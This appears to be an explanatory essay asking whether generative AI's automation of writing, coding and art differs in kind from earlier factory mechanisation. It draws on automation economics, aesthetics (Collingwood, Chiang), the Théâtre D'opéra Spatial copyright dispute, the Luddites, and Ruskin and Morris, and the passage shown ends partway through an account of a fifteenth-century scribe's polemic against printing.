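# Automating creative work and automating factory work: whether they differ in kind, and what that means for the backlash against generative AI

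## The claim and the terms it rests on

Generative AI is software that learns patterns from large numbers of existing works and produces new text, images, music or code on request. Image generators that anyone could use spread in 2022, and chatbots that could write essays and computer programs followed soon after. Illustrators, writers, programmers and their audiences have argued ever since about whether this software does to creative work what machines did to weaving and car assembly. A common view is that the two kinds of automation have little in common, because factory machines took over repetitive tasks and stayed where they were installed, while generative AI takes over non-repetitive work such as writing, coding and art, and can be copied at almost no cost. People who hold this view often add that the difference explains the hostility to generative AI.

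### The argument as people make it

In *Overwatch And Generative AI*, a thread on Blizzard Entertainment's forum for its video game Overwatch, players worried that studios would use generative AI to replace artists. One player objected that all automation removes jobs and that artists should not "receive a pass". Another answered that AI suits work like making thousands of identical components, but "Art is not a repetitive task". This player wrote that art deserves a different standard from factory automation because every piece is unique and needs inspiration that an AI cannot replicate.

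The answer combines a point about the work (art does not repeat) with a point about the machine (AI cannot experiment or feel inspired), and the two do not fit together well. If AI really cannot make art, artists would seem to have little to fear from it. A player further down the thread supplied the missing reason for worry, which is that companies pick whatever costs least at first, so they will use the software even if every game ends up with the same bland look.

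A better-known version came from Joanna Maciejewska, a science fiction and fantasy author and artist. On 29 March 2024 she wrote on X that the push for AI was going in the wrong direction. She wanted it "to do my laundry and dishes" so that she could make art and write, but it was doing the reverse. The post drew nearly three million views in less than a week, according to Upworthy's *Author explains why AI should do mundane jobs instead of art*. A day later she explained that she wanted AI to take over tasks people hate, such as tax returns, instead of "what we love to do and what makes us human", and that she had not been asking for a laundry robot.

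Maciejewska's version does not depend on AI being bad at art. Her line also falls in a different place from the Overwatch player's, because work that people love is not the same as work that does not repeat. People knit for pleasure even though knitting is repetitive, and most of us would gladly hand over writing a letter of complaint even though each one is new. It also matters whose work it is. In reply to a similar wish about cleaning bathrooms, the blogger at Thudfactor pointed out that some people do that for a living. *When Machines Paint, Humans Still Carry the Load* argues on behalf of such workers that the old hope was for machines to relieve them of physical toil, but that AI instead makes pictures and music while millions of people go on doing exhausting jobs.

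### Four claims

Put together, the popular argument consists of four claims:

1. Writing, coding and art are not repetitive, scalable tasks.
2. Physical automation does not travel.
3. Software copies itself without effort.
4. All this explains the reaction against generative AI.

Neither Maciejewska nor the Overwatch player mentions copying. Fuller versions of the argument include it because it would explain how one new product could affect illustrators everywhere at once, whereas a new loom affected the weavers around one mill. The claims are fairly independent. Someone could fully accept the claim about copying and still think that most commercial illustration is repetitive work.

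### Repetition and expression

Economists who study automation use the term "routine", which is more precise than "repetitive". A task is routine if a person can write it down completely as explicit rules that a conventional machine or program can follow. The definition comes from *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (Autor, Levy and Murnane, 2003), which began a long line of research on which jobs computers replace. One of its examples is moving a windshield into place on an assembly line. A household example is a washing machine's cycle, which fills, heats, turns, drains and spins in the same order every time. The paper's examples of non-routine tasks include driving through city traffic and reading messy handwriting on a cheque, which most adults can do without being able to say how.

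By this definition, a tedious task isn't necessarily routine. Sorting laundry is boring, but few people could write down how they tell a crumpled blouse from a pillowcase by sight and touch. Tax returns, Maciejewska's other example, come much closer to being routine. People can also make a task routine by rearranging the work around it. Autor and colleagues note that a well-controlled environment can substitute for flexibility. A dishwasher, for example, doesn't need to see the plates because someone has already put them in a rack inside a sealed box.

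Generative AI learns patterns from examples, so nobody has to write them down as rules. Developers start with a very large collection of text, images or recordings and a model, which is a mass of adjustable numbers with useless initial settings. They hide part of an example, have the model predict the missing part (the next word of a sentence, say, or the clean picture underneath some added noise), and adjust the numbers slightly to make the next prediction closer. After a great many corrections, the numbers capture patterns that run through the whole collection. The legal newsletter IP Update, summarising a US Copyright Office report of May 2025, describes this process as training models on large datasets to generate new content. Developers then refine the model for specific tasks, which they call post-training, and they increasingly look for improvement at this stage, according to heise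 online's *AI Safety Report 2026*. When a person types a request, or prompt, a text model answers by adding one likely word or fragment after another. An image model typically starts from random noise and removes it in steps until a picture that fits the request remains.

Generative AI can therefore take on tasks outside the economists' definition of routine. Quartz draws the popular contrast in the same place, saying that earlier automation mainly did repetitive physical or rule-based work, while generative AI writes, reasons and produces something new from a prompt. It is less clear whether those tasks are repetitive in the everyday sense. In a forum discussion titled *The preposterous notion of AI automating "repetitive" work*, one commenter distinguished work that repeats in its specifics, with the same input and output each time, from work that repeats only in its structure. A programmer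 who checks colleagues' proposed changes always reads the code, looks for faults and suggests improvements, but the code is different each time. Much ordinary writing is like this. Creative work could therefore repeat in its structure even if its specifics never do.

A further category is expressive work, whose product people value partly because it conveys what a particular person thought, felt or chose. A wedding speech is expressive, and the guests would mind learning that the best man had bought it. A toaster's safety leaflet is not expressive, although no simple set of rules would have produced it. When players in the *Overwatch And Generative AI* thread complained that AI art "feels empty", or that it cannot communicate personality or emotion, they were objecting to a lack of expression, and more varied images would not have satisfied them. Coding can be far from routine and still hardly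 expressive, because most users value a program for working. This is a problem for an argument that groups coding with writing and art.

### Travel and copying

Portability is how easily people can take an automated process that works in one place and use it in another. The claim that physical automation is not portable brings to mind machines like the power loom, which was so large that weaving had to move from homes into factories, according to Knowable Magazine. A domestic dishwasher is fairly portable, since it will run in almost any kitchen with water and a socket. A commercial bakery's production line is much less portable, because a second bakery has to buy its own line, install it, and adjust it to a different building and different recipes.

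Copying is a separate matter. Something is non-rival if any number of people can use it at once without using it up. A recipe is non-rival, and the oven is not, because while one household bakes in it nobody else can. Jones (2019), in *Paul Romer*, a review of the Nobel-winning economist who built a theory of growth on this property, sets it out with a short equation. Let Y be output, let A be the stock of ideas and instructions, and let X be everything rival, such as buildings, machines, materials and workers. Then

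Y = F(A, X).

To double its output, a firm can build and staff an identical second factory. It does not have to invent the product again, because both factories follow the same instructions:

F(A, 2X) = 2Y.

The equation somewhat blurs the contrast that the popular argument draws. The design of a loom is as non-rival as any program, and only the loom itself is rival. A generative model is non-rival, but the computers that run it are not. The loom and the model therefore differ in degree, in how much of the thing that does the work belongs to A and how much to X. A non-rival good also need not be portable. A payroll program that a firm built around its own unusual records costs almost nothing to copy but may be useless to another firm.

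The first copy of a work is the original text, design, recording or program, as distinct from the copies that people reproduce from it. The first copy of a novel takes the author months or years, and each printed book after that takes a little paper and ink. The National Academies' *Information Economics*, a primer from 2000, separates the cost of the first copy from the cost of reproduction and delivery. The cost of the first copy is the same however many people read the book. The cost of reproduction and delivery rises roughly with the number of readers when the copies are on paper or disc, but sending a file over the internet already cost well below a cent by then. Digital copies are also indistinguishable from their originals, as *Bundling Information Goods* observes, so a buyer gives up nothing by taking the copy.

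Machines in earlier centuries mostly automated reproduction. The Jacquard loom of 1801 wove patterns from punched cards, and Autor and colleagues mention a surviving set of more than 10,000 cards for a silk portrait of Jacquard. A weaver could use those cards to make the portrait repeatedly, but someone first had to design it and translate it into holes. A printing press likewise doesn't shorten the months an author spends writing, whereas generative AI automates work on the original.

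"Software copies itself" can therefore mean two things, though in both cases people do the copying. A finished picture or song costs next to nothing to reproduce, as it did before generative AI. The model that produces pictures is also a file, and every copy of it can make new pictures. Only the ease of copying the model is new, so an argument for treating generative AI differently has to rest on that.

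### The reaction

Backlash here means refusal, protest, boycott, political opposition and social penalties directed at a technology or the people who use it. One person's refusal counts. An artist in the *Overwatch And Generative AI* thread wrote that a single AI-generated voice line would be reason enough to quit the game. The same artist feared that studios would fire their artists. This is a fear of displacement, which means the loss of work or pay by people whose tasks a machine takes over.

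The claim that the special nature of creative work explains the backlash is causal, so it could be wrong even if the rest of the argument is right. The journalist Nilay Patel more or less supports it in an essay that Simon Willison (2026) excerpted on his blog. Patel blames "software brain", the habit of seeing the whole world as something to automate. "Not everything is a loop!", he writes, and people hate AI because "It flattens them". But people in the Overwatch thread also objected that AI steals from artists and that studios are greedy, and neither complaint is about repetition. The claim also implies that people should have been less hostile, or hostile in a different way, to machines that took over repetitive factory work. The Luddites, the English textile workers who broke machines in the 1810s, are the obvious case to check.

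### What would count as a difference in kind

A difference in kind is a difference in what sort of thing people are automating, not merely in the speed, cost or reach of the automation. Defenders of the popular argument that automating creative work is different in kind have to name a morally or economically important property that it has and automating factory work lacks.

Many true observations meet only half of this test. Image generators produce files and looms produce cloth, but that difference gives nobody a reason to treat the two differently. Losing one's living matters a great deal, but handweavers lost theirs too. Two candidates are more promising. One is that creative work is expressive, which would matter morally if people have some claim to reserve expression for humans. The other is that generative AI produces first copies, which would matter economically if making first copies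 was what kept creative workers in business.

Easy copying is the hardest candidate to classify as a difference in kind or degree. On Jones's account it looks like a difference of degree, since factories also run on designs that anyone can reuse. A large difference of degree can still have serious effects. If illustrators all over the world face the same new competitor in the same year, they have less time to find other work than weavers whose local mills converted one at a time. That would be a strong reason to help illustrators, but it would not show that art deserves a standard of its own, which is what the Overwatch player wanted to establish.

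In response to the popular argument, some people say that machines have taken over skilled and valued work before, and that artists, writers and programmers are the latest group affected. Others think ownership and consent matter more than the kind of work. In their view, the real grievance is that companies built their models from other people's work without asking or paying, and keep the proceeds.

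## The case that creative work is different in kind

Three arguments that automating creative work is different in kind are stronger than the claim that art does not repeat. The first is that earlier machines copied things somebody had already designed, while generative AI makes the design. The second is that creative work involves expression, which a machine with nothing to express cannot supply. The third is that makers lose something by not doing the work, even if the result is just as good. Someone could accept any one of these and reject the others.

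### Making the original

Better printing and record presses tended to help the people who made the originals, because one book jacket could now help sell fifty thousand books instead of five hundred. An image generator that produces a new jacket on request competes with illustrators for that work, and an illustrator who loses the commission doesn't benefit from extra demand for copies.

The programmer Jack Reeves argued that writing code is design work. His view counters the impression that the argument is weaker for code, where typing out a program seems like manufacturing a design made earlier at a whiteboard. According to his *C++ Journal* essay *What Is Software Design?* (1992), an engineering project ends in documents so complete that a separate manufacturing team can build the product without further help from the designers. The only document he could find in a software project that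 meets this standard is the source code, the text programmers write. The manufacturing team is then the compiler and linker, programs that turn source code into something a computer can run, and they do it so cheaply that building software is "almost free".

Reeves thought this explained why programmers rewrite so much. No manufacturer would accept redoing all of its output, but designers revise constantly and nobody thinks less of them. Bridge engineers test scale models in wind tunnels because they can't afford to build a bridge just to see whether it stands. Programmers can afford to build the program, so they run it and fix the design. Reeves rejected the picture of programmers as the construction workers of the industry, and wrote in *What Is Software Design: 13 Years Later* (2005) that he had not changed his mind.

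If he is right, compilers have always automated the manufacturing of software, and a model that writes source code automates its design. People who make the popular argument would then have a reason to group coding with writing and art, even if code isn't expressive.

A model given a short prompt does some of the designing, which separates it from a compiler. A design in Reeves's sense has to be complete, and he warned that a mistake in the smallest module can be as fatal as one in the overall plan. The prompt "Make a booking system for a dental surgery" leaves open what happens when two patients ask for the same slot, so the model has to fill that in. The distinction is weaker when a programmer hands over forty pages of requirements, because that programmer has already done a good part of the design. Such a prompt could be seen as source code in a very high-level language, with the model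 as one more compiler. Compilers took over the writing of machine instructions, which programmers once did by hand, and Reeves welcomed languages that let people state a design at a higher level.

The Danish computer scientist Peter Naur argued in *Programming as Theory Building* (1985) that the main product of programming is a theory in the programmers' heads, not a text. Having a theory, in his sense, means being able to do something and also to explain it and answer questions about it. Programmers who have the theory of a program can say which part of the world each piece deals with and why the piece is the way it is, and they can see how to extend the program sensibly.

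Naur's main example is a compiler that one group wrote and another group set out to extend. The second group was highly motivated and had the full annotated text and extensive written discussion of the design, but it kept proposing patches that would have wrecked the program's structure. The original programmers spotted these at once and suggested simple alternatives. Other programmers later took over the compiler without their guidance, and about ten years later the structure was still visible, but the additions had made it useless. Naur called a program dead once the team that understood it had broken up, even if it still ran. He also objected to treating programming as industrial production, with programmers as replaceable parts.

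On this view, a company that has a model write its software gets the code without the understanding that Naur considers the main product, and may own a program that nobody there understands. But Naur's evidence is thin, as he offers only two cases, which he knew directly or from people involved. His argument that only people can hold the theory of a program is also weaker than it was in 1985. He argued that no set of rules could capture the similarities a programmer has to recognise, but generative AI doesn't work from written rules. A model that could explain a program, justify its parts and extend it cleanly would pass Naur's tests for having the theory. His argument would then show only that the program's owners lacked it.

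Photography is also a problem for the first-copy argument. In the nineteenth century, portrait cameras made new likenesses that painters would otherwise have made by hand, so machines were making originals long before 2022. Anyone who wants to treat generative AI differently has to explain what a photographer contributes that a person typing a request does not.

### Finding out what one has to say

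People who argue that creative work is different in kind usually point to expression. One careful account of it is *The Principles of Art* (1938), in which the English philosopher R. G. Collingwood separated art from craft. He defined craft as work whose result the maker has planned beforehand. "The craftsman knows what he wants to make before he makes it," he wrote in a passage called *The Meaning of Craft*. By this definition, someone who sets out to make a table measuring somewhere between two feet by four and three feet by six is not a craftsman, because the plan is too vague.

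Art doesn't require such a plan. Collingwood gives the examples of a poet out walking who finds a line in his head, then another, and alters them until he likes them, and a sculptor playing with clay who finds it turning into a little dancing man. In his view, they are expressing an emotion. At first a person feels some disturbance but can't say what it is, and learns what it is by finding words or shapes for it. A joiner can be content with any table that fits the measurements, but someone trying to clarify one specific anger can't settle for expressing a similar one.

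Collingwood died in 1943, but others have applied his theory to generative AI. Someone who writes a prompt is like a customer ordering a table, because they specify the kind of picture they want and several different pictures might satisfy the request equally well. Collingwood also classed the skill of arousing feelings in an audience as a craft, not art. That helps his theory now, because it never relied on a work's emotional effect, which *What Makes Creation Human?* (2026) accepts is no longer enough to tell human from AI creation.

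Commissioned work is a harder problem for Collingwood. Most professional illustrators and composers work to order, and the client has settled the subject, size, mood and deadline before they start. He didn't conclude that they were all merely craftsmen. He allowed that a jar made to order may be a work of art, that a poet may be writing a sonnet on a subject an editor chose, and that the greatest works probably always involve some planning. The artist can still discover whatever the order leaves open.

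This reply lets the commissioned portrait count as art, but not an advertisement meant to make people hungry, because the advertiser has chosen the emotion in advance and the illustrator's job is to produce it. Collingwood would call that craft, however brilliantly the illustrator does it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collingwood’s Aesthetics* reports that he classed most literature and drama, including most of Shakespeare, as amusement, although he thought one work could be both amusement and art. According to the entry, the distinction is too severe because it implies that an artist, as an artist, cannot set out to write a tragedy.

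Collingwood's distinction therefore splits the creative industries and puts a lot of paid illustration in the same category as carpentry. It also doesn't set artists apart as a special group, because he thought that everybody expresses themselves, and at one point he wrote that every utterance and gesture is a work of art. His view gives us a reason to value expression wherever it occurs, including in a letter to a friend, but not much reason to protect one profession when joiners get no protection.

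### Counting choices

The science fiction writer Ted Chiang defends a version of this view that covers entertainment as well as high art. In *Why A.I. Isn't Going to Make Art* (2024), he argues that art results from making a lot of choices. A writer makes roughly one per word, so a ten-thousand-word story contains about ten thousand. Someone who types a hundred-word prompt makes about a hundred, and the program has to supply the rest. It can take something like an average of other writers' choices, which is bland, or imitate one writer, which is derivative.

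Chiang thinks his opponents have not worked in the medium if they believe that the big choices are the ones that matter and that the software merely carries them out. Novelists regularly meet strangers who offer them a great idea for a novel in exchange for half the proceeds, as if writing the sentences were a chore. He doubts that a good thriller would still work if someone replaced every sentence with an equivalent one. In a later interview with Princeton's Center for Digital Humanities, *The Incompatibilities Between Generative AI and Art* (2025), he said that a writer's medium is sentences and that he couldn't picture a technology offering greater control over them.

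Chiang suggests that photography probably didn't look like an art at first because there seemed to be so little to decide, but people gradually found a vast number of choices in it. He doubts that a text box offers as many. The film director Bennett Miller generated more than a hundred thousand images with the image generator DALL-E 2 to arrive at twenty for an exhibition. Chiang concedes that someone who worked through tens of thousands of words of instructions, with very fine control over the image, could deserve to be called an artist. But he thinks companies have little reason to build such a tool, since few customers want to spend months on a picture. In *Ted Chiang Is Wrong About AI Art* (2024), the journalist Matteo Wong shares the anger of artists but disagrees with Chiang's argument, writing that AI art is real though not revolutionary.

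Counting choices gives a difference of degree. A one-line prompt is at the bottom of the scale, Miller is somewhere higher up and an oil painting is near the top, but no point on the scale marks where art begins. Chiang's other argument does give a difference in kind. He says that language requires an intention to communicate, which ChatGPT lacks, so when it produces "I am happy to see you", no one is expressing happiness. He mentions a Google advertisement from the 2024 Olympics in which a father used the company's chatbot to compose his daughter's fan letter to an athlete. Viewers hated it. The girl's own letter would probably have been like thousands of others, but it would have been worth sending because she meant it. *LLMs Generate Kitsch* (2026) applies the same reasoning to literature, arguing that a model which samples likely next words has no artistic intention and so generally produces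 kitsch.

### 624 prompts

The best-known test case is *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, which won first prize for digital art in the emerging artists' division at the Colorado State Fair in August 2022. Jason Allen generated the original image with Midjourney, using at least 624 prompts and revisions, then edited it in Photoshop and enlarged it with another program. The two judges didn't know that Midjourney used AI, but later said they would have given him the prize anyway.

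Counting choices, as Chiang does, doesn't settle whether Allen was the artist. If the prompts averaged fifty words, he typed over thirty thousand words, enough that Chiang would be more willing to call him one. But many of the prompts presumably repeated most of the previous one, so he made fewer new choices than the word count suggests.

Allen applied to register the copyright in the whole picture, and the US Copyright Office refused. In *Defendants’ Response to Plaintiff’s Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Office argued that supplying ideas and picking among the results did not make him the author of Midjourney's image, however hard he had worked. Its main reason was that his prompts could not control what the picture looked like. The Office was willing to register his own changes if he disclaimed the rest, and it has registered thousands of works that people made with some use of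 AI.

Allen compares Midjourney to a camera and cites *Burrow-Giles v. Sarony*, the landmark case on photography, according to Mondaq's *When 600 Prompts Still Aren't Enough*. Romano Law's *AI-Assisted Art Faces Another Copyright Test* (2026) reported that in July 2026 he was still asking a federal court to overturn the refusal.

Copyright law decides ownership, so a court could rule either way without settling whether the picture is art. Still, control seems a better test than effort. Someone who turns down six hundred pictures makes many choices, but each is between finished pictures. Photographers also choose among hundreds of frames, and they don't decide where each leaf goes. But a photographer who keeps the same position, lens and light will get nearly the same photograph again, while an image model typically starts from fresh random noise, so the same prompt gives a different picture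 each time.

Collingwood's theory supports a more mixed conclusion. Allen's attorney told the Office that Allen had accepted the image because it attracted him and resembled what he had meant to create, which sounds like checking a result against a plan he already had. But another person might discover what they were after over six hundred rounds of prompting, and nothing in the theory excludes that, since the clay surprised the sculptor too. The expression argument therefore counts heavily against the one-line request, and much less against the rare user who works as Miller did.

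### The making as the reward

In *On why we write stories, and while we should reject gen-AI*, the novelist Joanne Harris writes that cave painters, who had no patrons or public, made art to tell fellow travellers "I MADE THIS. I WAS HERE." She thinks too many people have suffered for their art for amusement to be the main reason anyone makes it. If that's right, a machine that produces the finished story doesn't give writers what they wanted from writing it. Harris rejects the comparison of AI with the printing press and the word processor because those helped more people to read and write, whereas AI takes work away from creators, often using their own writing without consent.

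Saharan, Saharan and colleagues (2026), who teach and practise visual communication, make a more academic version of the argument in *What We Risk Losing When Creating Gets Easy*. They argue that friction, the way a material or a half-finished idea resists, is part of creative work. A designer sketching a layout commits to a line, finds that the composition doesn't quite work, and learns something about the problem from the failure. After enough of these failures the designer can tell good lines from bad ones, an ability they call judgment and say nobody can reduce to rules. Someone who asks a model for a layout gets a finished one and skips the small decisions that would have taught them this. Chiang makes the same point about students, comparing having ChatGPT write an essay to using a forklift in a weight room.

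The paper presents objections to its own argument through an invented debate between an Enthusiast and a Skeptic. The Enthusiast says that prompting has friction too, since a wrong result forces people to work out what they wanted. The Skeptic replies that this mostly teaches them to manage the system, and that they are thinking in words about work that will exist in lines and colours. Saharan and colleagues accept part of each argument and reject both outright refusal of the tools and uncritical use. They cite an experiment in which people were less creative when they edited an AI draft than when they wrote for themselves, except when the task was set up as co-creation. That suggests the loss depends partly on how people use the software.

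Some survey evidence supports the idea that AI is reaching the parts of work people enjoy. For *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?* (2026), Ranjit, Zhou and colleagues asked 202 American workers to rate 171 tasks from their own occupations. Workers were more likely to associate tasks that AI could plausibly do or speed up with creativity, happiness and freedom. They associated tasks less exposed to AI with relationships and face-to-face contact. This fits Joanna Maciejewska's complaint about laundry and art. But the researchers mostly chose computer-based tasks, so the study can't show that writers lose more than machinists did.

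One reply is that people can still make things, just as they still play chess even though programs have beaten every human player for years. Harris answers that the average professional author in her industry earns less than £7,000 a year, and that if the remaining paid work goes to AI, only the privileged will be able to carry on. The kind of judgment Saharan and colleagues describe also takes years to build, and many people build it through paid, routine jobs such as layouts and book jackets. These are good answers, but they shift the argument from the value of making things to wages.

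### If the output were as good

Chiang wrote in 2024 that AI fiction was terrible but might improve, and Harris says it will. An objection is performance-based if it disappears once the machine does the job well enough, and principle-based if it doesn't. The complaint that AI writing is bland is performance-based, so it would disappear if the writing became good enough. Whether the other objections would disappear too depends on the argument behind each one.

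The first-copy argument would still hold if machines made better book jackets, and the consequences for illustrators would be worse, because better jackets would replace more of them. Reeves's claim that writing source code is design doesn't depend on who writes it best. But the argument describes a change in what machines do without showing that the change is bad, so someone delighted by cheap book jackets can agree with every step.

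The argument from expression holds in part. Collingwood's account and Chiang's point about intention concern where a work came from, so a better poem from a model wouldn't answer them. Chiang also argues from the viewer's side. In an interview published by TU Dresden, he imagines a machine that makes a new, profoundly moving image at every press of a button, and suggests that nobody could respond to each one with rapture. He may be right, but a human painter who produced masterpieces at that speed would presumably wear us out too. A reader also can't find the missing intention in the words on the page. The expression argument therefore has practical force only for work that people value as expression, which probably excludes a payroll program, and only if people care about human origin once they know of it, which experimenters have tested.

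The argument that making has value in itself holds even if AI output gets much better. Harris says that such output would still be "just a simulation of life", and a student who hands in a flawless ChatGPT essay has still learned nothing from writing it. But of the arguments for a difference in kind, this one does the least to separate art from factory work. A joiner learns from wood that splits in the wrong place, and surveys suggest that many manual workers value their work for itself too. The argument gives makers a reason to keep making things, but it gives a café owner who needs a logo no reason to pay a person to make it.

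## The case that this is mechanisation again

People who think generative AI is mechanisation again usually begin by disputing the popular argument's assumption that factory work is repetitive by nature. They argue that much of it began as skilled craft and became repetitive because employers divided the craft into small steps, which machines then took over. Textile work looks mechanical to us partly because machines have done it for two hundred years. If they are right, illustrators and programmers are in roughly the position that stocking makers were in around 1810.

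### How factory work became repetitive

In *Of the Division of Labor*, the first chapter of *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), Adam Smith described workshops that divided pin-making into about eighteen operations. One man drew out the wire, another straightened it, a third cut it and a fourth sharpened the point. Smith had seen ten men in a small, poorly equipped workshop make more than 48,000 pins a day, or 4,800 each. He thought that the same men, working alone and without training in the trade, could not have made twenty pins a day each, and perhaps not even one.

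Someone who makes a whole pin keeps changing tasks, while someone who only sharpens points does the same thing all day. Smith thought this narrowing led to the invention of machines, because people who give their whole attention to one simple operation are likely to spot an easier way of doing it. He told of a boy whose job was to open and shut a valve on an early steam engine. The boy tied a string from the valve's handle to another part of the engine, so that the valve worked by itself and he could go and play.

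The mathematician Charles Babbage, who designed calculating machines, turned Smith's remark into a principle. Pasquinelli (2025), in *Vectors for Workers*, quotes his claim that dividing labour "suggests the contrivance of tools and machinery". Once each step needs only a simple tool, someone can combine the tools into a machine driven by one source of power. Dividing the work also saves employers money before any machine exists because, as Babbage pointed out in *On the economy of machinery and manufactures*, it lets them buy exactly as much skill as each step requires. A worker who makes the whole article has to be skilled enough for the hardest step, and earns that rate while doing the easy ones too.

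Babbage thought that this applied to mental work as well. His main evidence was a French project, which the historian Lorraine Daston's *Calculation and the Division of Labor, 1750-1950* (2017) describes. In 1791 the engineer Gaspard de Prony set out to calculate some two hundred thousand logarithms to at least fourteen decimal places, as a monument to the new metric system. He had read Smith, and decided to "manufacture my logarithms as one manufactures pins". A few distinguished mathematicians chose the formulas. Seven or eight people trained in algebra turned the formulas into numerical steps, and seventy or eighty workers who knew only elementary arithmetic did millions of additions and subtractions. Babbage saw that a machine could replace this last group, and designed his Difference Engine to do it.

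Prony's project suggests that the mechanisation of mental work began well before generative AI. Calculating logarithms takes thought, but he made most of it routine, in the economists' sense, by reorganising the people who did it. Pasquinelli places AI in the same history. In a passage from his book *The Eye of the Master*, published by e-flux, he argues that labour has to become mechanical before machinery can replace it. He calls machine learning "homologous" to the design of industrial machines because both imitate how people already organise a task.

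Dividing the work is a common route to mechanisation but not the only one. Plenty of handwork was repetitive before anyone divided it. Smith knew of boys under twenty who could each make over 2,300 nails a day while doing the whole job, from blowing the bellows to shaping the head. He also thought farm work was hard to divide, since the same person often ploughed, sowed and reaped as the seasons changed, yet machines later did all three.

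More importantly, generative AI mostly didn't take this route. Publishers did not first divide the painting of book jackets into separate operations, as pin factories did with pin-making. Some commercial art does run on divided labour (comic-book publishers often split a page between a penciller, an inker, a colourist and a letterer), but developers trained image generators on finished pictures, including pictures that one person made alone. Pasquinelli partly allows for this. He says that one model can imitate very different activities, and he calls machine learning "the automation of automation". But if software can learn the structure of a task from examples, employers no longer need to simplify the task first, which changes how automation happens. The history of the pin factory shows that factory work is not repetitive by nature, but not that illustration became automatable in the same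 way.

### The Luddites

The Luddites, the best-known opponents of mechanisation, were not unskilled people doing repetitive jobs. The movement began among the framework knitters of Nottinghamshire, who were themselves machine operators and made stockings on a hand-operated stocking frame. Most worked at home on frames they rented from a master, according to The Victorian Web.

The knitters objected to particular uses of the machine. Employers were using wide frames to make large pieces of cheap material, which was then cut and sewn into stockings. These "cut-ups" came apart more easily than stockings knitted in one piece, and hosiers passed them off as the better kind. Knitters also objected to "colts", workers who had not completed an apprenticeship. The University of Nottingham also lists frame rents and payment in goods instead of money among their grievances, at a time when war was hurting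 exports and men were giving up stockings for trousers.

In March 1811 knitters tried to negotiate higher wages and an end to cut-ups, but the talks failed. Kevin Binfield's account for Murray State University dates the first smashing of frames in Ludd's name to 11 March, in the village of Arnold. Knitting Together's *Luddite frame breaking* counts 63 broken frames there, 200 more across the county in the next three weeks, and over 800 by 1812. The Victorian Web puts the total at about a thousand by February 1812. A reward poster reproduced in Transformer's *History suggests the AI backlash will fail* describes men with pistols, hammers and clubs forcing their way into a knitter's house at Lenton, hitting him and breaking five frames. The knitters thought they had the law on their side, and their declaration of 1 January 1812, reprinted in the Marxists Internet Archive's *The Luddites and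 the Combination Acts*, claimed that a charter from Charles II gave them the power to destroy offending frames.

In Yorkshire, croppers were the core of the movement. They finished woollen cloth by raising its surface fibres and cutting them level with heavy hand shears. The gig mill and the shearing frame threatened to replace them, and attacks there began in early 1812, according to History Today's *Yorkshire’s Luddites*. Croppers were well paid. An early description of the trade in Spartacus Educational's *Cloth Dressers* says that an able one "will earn great wages". Its writer also blames the croppers for the new machines, saying their unreliable habits had cost employers money at busy times. The writer clearly had little sympathy for them, but the remark suggests that employers wanted the machines partly to stop depending on skilled men.

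The National Archives' *Record revealed* notes that Luddites also petitioned, held public protests and wrote to officials. Some historians see the machine breaking as a form of wage bargaining. The government sent about 12,000 soldiers and made machine breaking punishable by death, and the machines kept spreading. Parissa DJangi's *Before AI skeptics, Luddites raged against the machine … literally* (2025) reports that a court at York sentenced seventeen Luddites to hang in January 1813.

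The croppers resembled illustrators in several ways. They trained for years, earned more than most workers, and took pride in a skill that employers wanted to do without. Luddites complained that the machines made shoddy goods, much as people now complain that AI pictures are bland. Most Luddites made stockings or cloth, yet they were at least as hostile as today's artists. This is evidence against the claim that the special nature of creative work explains the backlash.

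But the comparison doesn't answer the argument from expression. Buyers of woollen cloth wanted an even surface and didn't care what the cropper felt or chose while cutting it. The Luddites' case shows that earlier machines took over skilled and valued work, which the popular argument tends to omit. Defenders of the mechanisation view need a different example to show that earlier machines also took over expressive work.

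### Gothic masons and glass beads

The Victorian art critic John Ruskin thought that factories had destroyed expressive work on an enormous scale. In "The Nature of Gothic", a chapter in the second volume of *The Stones of Venice* (1853), he admired the uneven carving on medieval cathedrals because it showed that the masons had been free to invent, even though letting them think meant accepting mistakes. He argued that an employer who demands perfect regularity has to turn the worker into a tool, because someone who begins to imagine things will no longer cut as precisely as a machine.

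Ruskin answered Smith directly. "It is not, truly speaking, the labour that is divided; but the men," he wrote, and he complained that the intelligence left to each man was not enough to make a whole pin. His example was glass beads. Workers drew the glass into rods, and men then sat all day chopping them into pieces, with no part in any design. Ruskin preferred old Venetian glass, though it was often muddy and clumsy, to the clear and accurately cut English glass of his day, because the Venetian makers invented a new design for every glass.

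The Venetian example bears on the argument that generative AI is new because it makes first copies. If Ruskin was right about Venice, each of those glasses was a kind of first copy. A factory that makes ten thousand identical glasses from one pattern still needs a designer, but not ten thousand small acts of design. On this account, industrial machines reduced the amount of original work people did by copying one original many times, whereas generative AI produces new originals itself.

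William Morris, the designer and socialist, took Ruskin's idea further. When his Kelmscott Press reprinted the chapter in 1892, he wrote in the preface that it taught that "art is the expression of man's pleasure in labour". In his lecture "Useful Work versus Useless Toil", he argued that good work offers the hope of rest, a useful product and pleasure in the work itself. He also complained that so-called labour-saving machines mainly turned skilled workers into unskilled ones. But he had no objection to machines for unpleasant jobs. In the ideal society of his novel *News from Nowhere* (1890), people use excellent machinery for work that would be irksome by hand, and do without it wherever handwork is a pleasure. Joanna Maciejewska asked for nearly the same thing in 2024 when she wanted AI to do her laundry.

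Ruskin probably made the Middle Ages sound better than they were. While some masons carved leaves as they liked, others must have spent their days squaring blocks, and medieval women spun thread for hours with nothing to invent. The change is also hard to reverse. Morris's firm, for example, sold its handmade goods mostly to well-off people. Still, if even part of Ruskin's account is right, Collingwood's kind of expression was common in ordinary trades until factories removed it, and generative AI is a later stage of the same loss.

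That conclusion gives artists little reason to stop complaining. People who say "this is just mechanisation again" usually mean that the earlier round turned out fine, so this one will too. But Ruskin and Morris thought the earlier round was a disaster for the people who worked in it, and someone who agrees with them can object to both rounds while accepting that nothing new in kind is happening.

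### A scribe against the printing press

Quarrels over creative trades also began long before computers. Filippo de Strata was a friar and scribe on the Venetian island of Murano. Some time between August 1473 and December 1474, a few years after printing reached Venice, he wrote a Latin polemic asking the Doge, the city's chief magistrate, to suppress the presses. History of Information's *Scribe Filippo de Strata's Polemic Against Printing* has the full text in English. He called writing "a maiden with a pen, a harlot in print". He said that printers sold their books so cheaply that "a true writer dies of hunger", that young girls were reading Ovid to learn how to sin, and that men could now turn themselves into doctors in three years for a little money.

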